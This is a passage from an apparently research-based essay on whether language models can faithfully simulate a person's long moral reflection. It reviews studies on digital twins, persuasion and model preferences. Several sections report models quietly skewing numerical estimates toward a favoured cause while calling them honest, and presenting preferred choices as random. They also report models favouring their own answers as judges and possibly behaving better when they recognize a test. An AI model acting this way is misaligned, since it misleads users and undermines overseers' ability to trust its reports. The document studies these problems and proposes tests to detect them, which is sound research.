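In the third case, if *b* is the shift per step and *k* is the fraction of the error that each step removes, the error settles at

$$\frac{b}{k}$$

so halving the correction doubles the lasting error. A lasting error of 0.5 could reverse a leaning of +0.3, but not a firm conviction of +3.

Omission bias seems likely to accumulate, because it would favor Marta's present habits every time she considered changing them. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, it would act like extra weight on faithfulness to her starting commitments. A preference for the word "no" could cancel out if half the questions were about whether she would keep a belief and half were about whether she would give it up. The effects of emotional stories might even grow from step to step, since a gloomy passage could lead to a harsh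 judgment, which would then be part of the input for the next judgment.

The pull back towards her other beliefs is the hardest part to predict. The simulated Marta would check her views using the same model that had distorted them, and it might make the same mistake again.

All of this is conjecture. The experiments measured how far a model's answer shifts on one question, and none of them followed a shift through a long chain of judgments. Kim and Flanigan came closest, but they only observed an answer change once under pressure. Shaw and colleagues mention that inconsistencies can compound in social settings, but their experiments did not test this.

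Researchers could directly measure whether bias from a question's wording accumulates. They could start two copies of a simulation of Marta's reflection from the same point and, at every step, ask one whether she would keep a belief and the other whether she would give it up. Repeating each version several times would show how far copies drift apart by chance. If the gap between the two versions kept growing well beyond that, the bias would be accumulating. If the gap levelled off, the researchers could see how large the lasting error was.

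## How well language models predict particular people

A predictor without the biases common to language models could still be wrong about Marta, because predicting her answers also requires knowing how she differs from other people. Researchers call a model that stands in for one real person a digital twin. The simplest way to make one is to put an interview transcript or the person's survey answers into the model's prompt and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. Developers can also fine-tune the model, either on the person's own writing or on data showing how other people with known histories answered the same questions.

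### Twins compared with people's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since revised it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys, games and experiments, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

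The table shows how often different predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers kept the target questions out of the information they gave the model. They also dropped test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer |
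|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| Another model given both, fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was 85 percent of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers, so the raw agreement was lower. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 with both sources scores about 92 percent, but giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 percent. The model closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

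A larger set of tests was less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, whose answers were about 82 percent consistent when questions were repeated. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their digital twins, which were language models given each person's earlier answers. Accuracy depended on how far apart the two answers were on the scale, so a twin that was one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only a person's demographics, 0.734 for the model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

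The full profiles were more useful for telling people apart. Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose Marta would answer 2 on some question, and a colleague with a similar background would answer 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins with full profiles might answer 3 for Marta and 5 for her colleague. This order is right, but each answer is still one point off. Getting the order right doesn't help the AI much, because it needs to know what Marta would conclude about meat, not whether she would oppose it more than her colleague would.

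The two projects' results probably differ partly because of what they asked. Park and colleagues predicted some of a person's survey answers from their other answers in the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, as a long reflection would. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the full profiles and on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. A person's five hundred answers may therefore contain little information about how they will respond to something new, in which case a better language model wouldn't help much.

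### Errors that run in one direction

Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues found the same when their model knew only the person's demographics, but with richer information its answers were closer to the person's own. The model given both sources agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent.

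According to Park and colleagues, two-hour interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For the other half, the model had to rely mainly on what it had learned about people in general. Marta's messages would provide much less evidence of what she would think after years of philosophy.

The views that fill these gaps are skewed. Answers from Peng and colleagues' twins showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins' answers also tended to be socially desirable, so a twin's answers might show more concern about pigs than Marta feels.

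Twins may also react too strongly to what they read. Even with both sources of information, Park and colleagues' simulations exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9. Part of the exaggeration comes from the lack of variation in the simulated answers, because the measure divides each effect by the spread of the answers. Five experiments are too few to generalize from, but if moral arguments had similarly exaggerated effects, the simulated Marta would be easier to sway than the real one.

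Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some groups may be harder to predict because they answer less consistently. When Park and colleagues gave the model both sources of information, the gaps in its accuracy by education and income were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance was larger than when the model was given only demographics.

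These errors could matter more for a whole population than for Marta alone. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave a survey to simulated Koreans with detailed life stories. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose an identical pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real people. CEV acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so an AI carrying it out could mistake this uniformity for agreement among the people themselves.

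### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors and relatives already have to predict judgments that a person can't give. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, relatives should choose as she would if she were able to. Earp and colleagues report that when no treatment is clearly better, relatives guess correctly only slightly more often than chance.

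According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to predict a patient's choice statistically from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind ignores the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. It would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. As far as Earp and colleagues knew, nobody had yet built or tested a P4.

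The twin studies suggest that the original objection could apply to P4s too. If a model with 500 of a person's answers is barely more accurate than one with only her demographics, a P4 might mostly repeat population statistics in the patient's own style. The models that Earp and colleagues cite as encouraging precedents imitate how particular people write and argue, which is different from predicting their medical choices. Park and colleagues' results give more reason for hope, but only where the person has already said a lot about related questions, and few 26-year-olds have written about artificial feeding. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the design and proposes a different AI tool.

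A P4 would also involve modeling choices. Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on the records more times. Earp and colleagues would judge such adjustments partly by their effect on accuracy, but nobody can ask S whether a prediction is right. Developers could test a P4 on volunteers who can answer. However, a healthy volunteer's answer about life in a vegetative state is itself a guess about a condition she has never experienced.

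The prediction about S is still less ambitious than the one about Marta. S's relatives want to know what she would choose with the values she had, not how a century of reflection would have changed those values.

### The anchoring problem

Someone who is still using a personal AI adviser can correct it, but the adviser then has to decide whether to accept the correction. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an adviser with one model of who its user is now and another of who she hopes to become. Its advice is meant to bring her closer to the person she hopes to become.

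Suppose Marta once told such an adviser that she wanted to be a vegetarian. When a host offers her meat, the adviser reminds her of this, and she replies that she has no such aim. The adviser's model of her may be wrong, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse because she wants the meat.

Lang calls the difficulty of choosing a reference point for advice the anchoring problem, which is unrelated to anchoring bias. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds Marta to the values she started with and may ignore a genuine change, while one that "chases the horizon" follows whatever self she now wishes to become and may treat every lapse as a new ideal.

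Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. By default, the adviser supports the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, and it asks for better reasons when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. This is another form of the presumption in favor of existing commitments, and someone has to decide how strong to make it. Lang argues that the designers can't leave their theory of how values change entirely to the user. If Marta could revise the rules the adviser uses to judge her revisions, approving such a revision would undermine the adviser's authority to approve it.

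Reasoning together also requires Marta to take part. In an extrapolation, the AI would write both the adviser's questions and her replies. If the simulated Marta gave up meat in her third year and went back to it in her fifth, the AI would have to decide whether she had learned something or lapsed, without hearing from the real Marta.

### Predicting how people change their minds

Extrapolation requires predicting opinions that people don't have yet. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 British participants to rate statements on three subjects, including universal basic income, on a five-point scale before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each participant.

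When given a participant's starting opinion, five of the six models showed no overall bias, but their predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points. Without the starting opinion, all six failed, and demographic and personality details did not consistently help. The models also predicted opinion changes more often than they occurred, but the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones.

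The models also could not predict which comments people would find convincing. This may be the most serious failure for Marta's case, because a predictor has to predict at every step whether an argument would persuade her. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports only slight agreement between models and people on whether real arguments change minds.

Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up over a long simulation, since each prediction depends on an accurate starting opinion and an error in one step makes the next step's starting opinion less accurate. They tested only a single step, so they did not measure how fast errors accumulate.

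A deliberative poll approximates extrapolated reflection more closely. Organizers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss the issue, then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

Jang and colleagues compared simulated participants with those in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who took a side.

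| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |

All six simulations ended with a majority against the reactors, while the real panel supported them. The debates had little effect on this result. When agents saw only their own earlier statements, the final percentages changed by at most 9 points. The models also correctly stated the real panel's decision when Jang and colleagues asked them directly.

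Two further results show how easily a predictor could influence a simulated reflection. In debates on other Korean policy questions, about half of the agents built on one of the models changed sides when they weren't reminded of their starting positions. A one-line reminder sharply reduced switching in all six models. In the reactor study, Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current view, and 81 to 93 percent switched sides when the argument was labeled as coming from their own previous turn. An AI could therefore keep the simulated Marta's view fixed by reminding her of it, or change it by attributing an opposing argument to her. People in the choice blindness experiment also defended opinions they wrongly believed were their own.

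The reactor study was a difficult test for the models. Each agent's profile contained only five facts about the respondent, and the real panel spent three days in discussion with experts and moderators. Jang and colleagues could compare the agents with the panel only as groups, because the organizers had not released individual answers from the later surveys.

Researchers could run a better test by interviewing people before a deliberative poll, recording a prediction for each person, and comparing it with that person's opinion afterwards. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes three polling events with discussion transcripts and surveys from before and after, which is much of the data such a test would need. The researchers should also check whether a twin does better than a prediction that nobody will change their mind. That prediction would have been within about two points for the Korean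 panel as a whole, though individual members may have changed their minds in opposite directions.

### The missing answer

Even a twin that passed this test would have predicted only what people thought after a few days with one set of materials. Researchers can check predictions only against answers people give, and nobody has completed an idealized reflection. Two predictors could be equally accurate about Marta's views today and after a weekend of discussion, and still disagree about what she would conclude after a century of reflection.

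A twin's errors about the present Marta might not count against it as a predictor of her idealized self. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans" whose values come partly from the underlying model. Such a twin is a poor copy of Marta as she is now, but an idealized Marta should also be more rational and better informed. If the twin opposes eating meat and she doesn't, her present answers can't show whether the difference reflects what she would conclude with more knowledge or the model's own values.

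## Evidence that AI systems shift moral views and have preferences of their own

To steer Marta's reflection, an AI would need the ability to change her conclusion and a motive for preferring one conclusion over another. A predictor that writes both the arguments and her replies could make up a change of mind. But if well-chosen arguments would also change the real Marta's mind, even a faithful simulation could reach the conclusion the AI preferred. Experiments on persuasion help show how far an AI could slant a faithful simulation.

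### Shifting people's moral principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts regardless of their results, and the other from utilitarian principles, which favor whatever produces the most well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

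In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce a better result overall, so utilitarianism and deontology disagree. In the other ten, the benefits are too small to outweigh the harm, and both theories condemn it. Someone who rejects the harm in all 20 has a deontological inclination, while someone who rejects it only when the benefits are small has a utilitarian one. The researchers calculated a separate score for each inclination. A score difference of 1 is about one standard deviation between people.

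| Model and inclination measured | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model, deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model, utilitarian inclination | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model, utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian model, deontological inclination | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

Each model raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8, and roughly three quarters of the increase remained two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. However, the final test used the same dilemmas people had discussed with the model, so some people may have remembered their verdicts without changing their principles.

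A second experiment tested whether the effect extended to other questions. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclination, and the researchers estimate that this lowered agreement with the policies by 0.20 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, with statistically significant estimates for ten of the 11. They detected no such indirect effect for the utilitarian model. Lyu and colleagues suggest that omission bias explains the difference, since people who reject a new policy avoid responsibility for the harm it might do. If so, the deontological model might make Marta more opposed to killing pigs but also more wary of a law against factory farms.

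This is weak evidence about real decisions. Participants only imagined that their local government was considering the policies and said how they would vote. The estimates also come from a statistical model that assumes the change in inclination causes the change in policy views. The experiment did not test this assumption directly, because it randomly assigned only the chatbots.

### AI against expert persuaders

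In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with an AI model raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, raised it by 8.3.

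The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to short messages at human speed, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

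A predictor could therefore slant Marta's reflection by giving her thirty facts about slaughterhouses and ten about small farms, even if every fact was true. Requiring an equal number of arguments on each side wouldn't prevent this, because one argument can contain many facts.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation might therefore have little influence on years of real reflection, but in a simulation of that reflection, the predictor could supply new arguments at every step. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

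The fourth study measured behavior by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The researchers in these studies told the models to persuade. AI had less influence in an experiment on advice reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). People donated £25.80 on average after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without any, and these differences could be due to chance. The two projects differ in many ways, but an AI's influence may depend heavily on whether it is trying to persuade.

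### Do models have consistent preferences?

An AI with no initial preference between the answers, like the one that planned Marta's meals, can still gain from steering. A model that already prefers some outcomes would have a more direct motive to steer.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for a single ranking that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome has an average value *m* and a variance *v*, which allows for inconsistent answers. To compare two outcomes, the researchers divide the gap between their average values by a measure of the inconsistency:

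$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The model then chooses the first outcome with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 0.5 when the two average values are equal and approaches 1 as the first outcome's average rises further above the second's. If the first average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the first outcome 84 percent of the time.

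This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. Some preferences were alarming, such as valuing an AI's own existence above human well-being.

But the method removes one kind of instability before measuring consistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. A model can therefore have a consistent ranking on average while many of its individual answers depend on the order of the options. A single prediction of whether an argument would convince Marta would not benefit from this averaging.

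Other kinds of rewording also affect models' answers. Huang found that some models strongly favored particular answer words, though their numerical moral ratings were fairly steady. Shaw and colleagues shifted models' moral judgments with irrelevant stories. Models may be no steadier when they judge on someone else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable set of dollar values could reproduce the numbers models give when they convert a person's description of what she wants into numerical judgments. As its title indicates, the judgments were not consistent enough.

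Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a standard survey about the sources of moral judgment. The models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. If this pattern continues, the choice of predictor could matter more for Marta as models improve.

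### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A preference that appears only in a questionnaire would give a model no motive to steer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the ranking exercise with seven newer models, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition. If one text won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked highly, and if the other won, the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked low.

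Blinded judges preferred the text written for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. The models could write better, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of their comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings.

However, an AI could steer Marta's reflection without writing better. The experiment measured effort, and choosing which argument comes first takes no extra effort. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that those preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. Making a prediction about Marta is more like giving advice than competing in an essay competition.

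Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for their most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would land on the good side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

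In one case, an estimate below 40 million from Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a good donation. The model first calculated 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions, which gave 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. It described its answers as honest. A predictor could similarly revise its assumptions about Marta until it predicted that she would give up meat.

The models' estimates may partly have reflected a tendency to please the user, who presumably wanted the money to go to a good cause. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity, Claude models' estimates still favored the user, though less strongly.

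In another of their tests, models stated their preferences among leisure activities, and in separate conversations were asked to pick at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they preferred, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly, and mostly presented their picks as random.

### Models judging their own work

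A predictor also has to judge text, for instance when deciding whether an argument would convince Marta. Several studies reported that models acting as judges favor their own answers, but some of this apparent favoritism comes from poor judgment, because a model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to recognize the right answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control that separates a judge's preference for its own answers from its tendency to choose wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40 percent of the time. The researchers replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge now prefers the wrong answer 35 percent of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference.

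About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance with this control. On reading questions, the self-preference rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fell from 30 percent to slightly below zero, meaning it was harder on its own mistakes. Some bias remained on open-ended requests, where a panel of other models had decided which answers were better. The three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no self-preference on these requests, but those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters favored their own inferior answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. These results cover only one family of models, but they may be relevant to questions about Marta, which are also open-ended.

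Labels can have a similar effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges shift their verdicts in both directions when an answer is labeled as their own or as another model's. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labeled Claude Opus 3 than to those labeled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

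If the same model writes some of the arguments Marta considers and also decides which ones convince her, self-preference could make her too receptive to the model's arguments and less receptive to those from books or friends. That would change her conclusion even if the model had no preference about meat.

### Steering or a lean absorbed in training

A model can also favor one conclusion because of tendencies it acquired in training, regardless of the conclusion's consequences. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas while playing people of different ages, ideologies and personalities. All but one of the models blamed the person telling the story more than human judges did. GPT-4o's average judgment was on the blaming side of the scale for every kind of person it played. A model with this tendency might predict that Marta would judge herself harshly for eating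 bacon, and that someone who felt guilty about giving up bacon would judge themselves harshly for that.

By contrast, some models steered their giraffe estimates towards a preferred result. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to raise its estimates when a high number helped the good cause and lower them when a low number did. Betley and colleagues say that Claude models are either unaware that they are adjusting their estimates or aware of it and dishonest.

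Researchers could measure a lean that stays the same across situations and correct a prediction for it. Steering would be harder to correct for, because it could change with what is at stake and might disappear when a model predicts that someone will check its work.

Reading the output may not reveal which of these happened. A predictor that steers and one that has absorbed a bias could both open with the slaughterhouse footage and end with Marta giving up bacon in her third year. An unbiased predictor might occasionally produce the same record. Betley and colleagues could detect bias only by comparing many answers, and they say their method can't determine whether any particular answer was biased. A model's stated reasoning may not help either. They found that Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning typically described the estimate as honest and almost never acknowledged the threshold's influence.

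### An experiment that would test for steering

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a model that predicts someone's reflection moves the conclusion towards its own preference. The experiments on giraffe estimates and leisure choices come closest, but neither required a model to simulate a person changing her mind.

Researchers could start with two copies of one model and train one to prefer a world without meat and the other to prefer a world with it. Using copies matters because off-the-shelf models differ in many ways besides their preferences. The researchers would confirm the preferences with paired choices, then give both copies Marta's file and let them choose the arguments, their order and the length of the reflection. In half of the runs they would say that nobody will act on the prediction, and in the other half that hospitals will base their menus on it. With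 invented results, the share of runs in which Marta gives up meat might look like this:

| Predictor | Nobody will act on it | Hospitals will act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to prefer no meat | 60% | 75% |
| Trained to prefer meat | 50% | 35% |

The copies differ by 10 points when nothing depends on the answer. This could be because training a model to prefer a world without meat may also change its beliefs about what people would conclude. The gap grows to 40 points when the prediction has consequences, and the extra 30 points would be evidence of steering. If the higher stakes only made the models more cautious, both copies should move in the same direction.

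A gap that stayed at 10 points would be harder to interpret. Both copies might only have a lean they absorbed, or they might steer in every run because they believe someone may act on their predictions even when told that nobody will. They might also recognize the test and behave unusually well. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many people's files, including some from people with firm views on the question, whose conclusions should be harder to move.

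The comparison would show that the copies disagree about Marta, but not which is closer to the truth. To find that out, the researchers would also have to test both copies on a short reflection that people actually complete, such as a deliberative poll.

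## Proposals for a neutral extrapolation

If copies of a predictor with opposite preferences reach different conclusions about Marta, an obvious remedy is an extrapolation procedure that doesn't favor any conclusion. People who propose such procedures define neutrality differently. Some want the conclusion not to depend on the AI's preferences. Others want no argument to have an advantage because of its position or wording, or want Marta herself to approve of the procedure. Researchers can test for each of these, and a predictor could pass one test and fail the others.

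### Independence from the AI's values

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong suggests changing arbitrary details of how designers score an AI's success to see whether the values people end up with also change. Drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any values, so an AI told to satisfy human preferences might give people preferences that are easy to satisfy. Which preferences are easiest depends partly on those scoring details. Armstrong calls a learning process honest if people's final values don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values.

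Suppose designers swapped the points for the AI that plans Marta's meals, so that it earned 10 for satisfying a vegetarian Marta and 1 for satisfying a meat-eating one. An AI that couldn't influence her would behave the same under both scorings, because it would have to satisfy whatever values she had. An AI that could influence her would push her towards meat under the old scoring and away from it under the new one. Comparing the two runs would expose the result of such pressure, which Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic.

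But the AI might instead turn Marta into someone who agrees with anything it suggests. That would help the AI under either scoring, so both runs would produce the same Marta and the test would detect nothing wrong. Armstrong admits that his idea fails in this case.

In a simulation, researchers could partly repair the test by copying the final Marta, having the AI recommend pork to one copy and lentils to the other, and seeing whether both agreed with it. Some deference would be reasonable if the AI knew more than she did, so someone would have to decide how much deference is too much. This check seems especially important for extrapolated reflection, because a predictor that writes all of Marta's replies could easily make her too agreeable by accident.

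The test also can't detect a bias unrelated to the AI's preferences. Two copies of a model might have opposite preferences for Marta but share the same omission bias, and both might then predict that she would keep eating meat.

A stricter version of independence would require the AI not to care at all what the person ends up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks this fits most people's intuitions about manipulation. But he also wants advanced AI to explain unfamiliar and important truths, and he doubts that an AI can do that without caring whether the listener understands. Since what people believe affects what they want, an AI that plans how to correct Marta's beliefs is also, to some extent, planning what she will want. A predictor could reduce this problem by working equally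 hard to make the simulated Marta understand every argument, whichever side it supports.

### Symmetry between arguments

The predictor could take equal treatment much further by presenting all the arguments in every order and in matched wordings, then averaging the conclusions. Researchers already do this on a small scale. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes presenting both orders of a pair as standard practice. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gave models a moral questionnaire with the answer scale running in each direction and averaged the scores. It claims only that the average doesn't depend on the direction of the scale, not that it is closer to the truth than either score.

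Five arguments have 120 possible orders. If each argument also has two wordings, there are 3,840 versions of the reflection to simulate. A random sample of 400 versions would usually be enough to estimate the share ending in each conclusion to within about five percentage points, however many versions there were.

The order of the answer options may hardly matter for simple questions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 82.7 percent of combinations of model and question gave the same answer in all 33 trials, 12 of which reversed the order of the options. The main exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers to yes-or-no questions shifted by up to 23.3 percentage points.

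Order matters more when a model has to weigh opposing arguments, which is closer to what a predictor does. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) had models judge 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Most of the models did not consistently favor the first or the second side. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning reversed its decision most often, yet the side presented first won 51 percent of its trials. Averaging over both orders would hide this instability.

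Averaging can also produce a contradiction. In the earlier example of a dialectical system, Marta had three claims about her bacon that couldn't all be true, and she gave up whichever came last. Each claim comes last in two of the six possible orders, so she keeps it in the other four. A predictor that reported the majority view on each claim would attribute all three to her, although she doesn't accept all three in any order.

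Even a perfect average over orders depends on how someone has divided up the arguments. In the earlier toy model, the person who halved opposing arguments ended up positive in one of the two orders of P (+2) and Q (−2). Now suppose the predictor splits Q into three parts worth −2/3 each, perhaps by discussing pigs, hens and cows separately. The total strength of each side stays the same, but the results change:

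| Position of P among the four arguments | Final leaning |
|---|---|
| First | +1 |
| Second | −0.67 |
| Third | −1 |
| Fourth | −1 |

If all orders are equally likely, she now ends up positive only a quarter of the time. A predictor could therefore steer the answer by choosing how to divide up the arguments, even if it shuffles them fairly.

The two sides' arguments may also differ in quality. When Suttle and Lillis paired the strongest and weakest of the models that wrote the legal arguments, the stronger one won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Having one model write both sides wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, such as moral dilemmas. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they already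 favored. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant. So matching arguments on either persuasiveness or quality could make them less equal on the other.

Carro and colleagues also found that the judge favored the second speaker when debaters took turns. They couldn't correct for this by swapping the speeches, because the second debater was replying to the first and the reply would have made no sense if it came first. Much of what Marta would consider in a long reflection would be replies to earlier arguments, so many of the possible orders would make no sense either.

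Wording is harder to average over than order, because there is no complete list of ways to word an argument. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested many versions of one stock-trading scenario, and DeepSeek V3.1's rate of misconduct differed by 70.7 percentage points between the versions with the highest and lowest rates. Rewording the sentences had larger effects than changing names and other incidental details. Anyone averaging over wordings also has to decide which ones mean the same thing, and people can disagree about whether "pork" and "the flesh of a pig" do.

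### Google DeepMind's test of consistency

A model that gives the same verdict in every order may still judge poorly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind studied whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments also improves its moral judgments.

To train a small model, Gemma-4 4B, a larger model first extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program then kept the 156 in which someone could fulfill either of two duties but not both. Gemma argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, writing eight answers each time. It then judged its own answers by comparing every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that did best in these comparisons.

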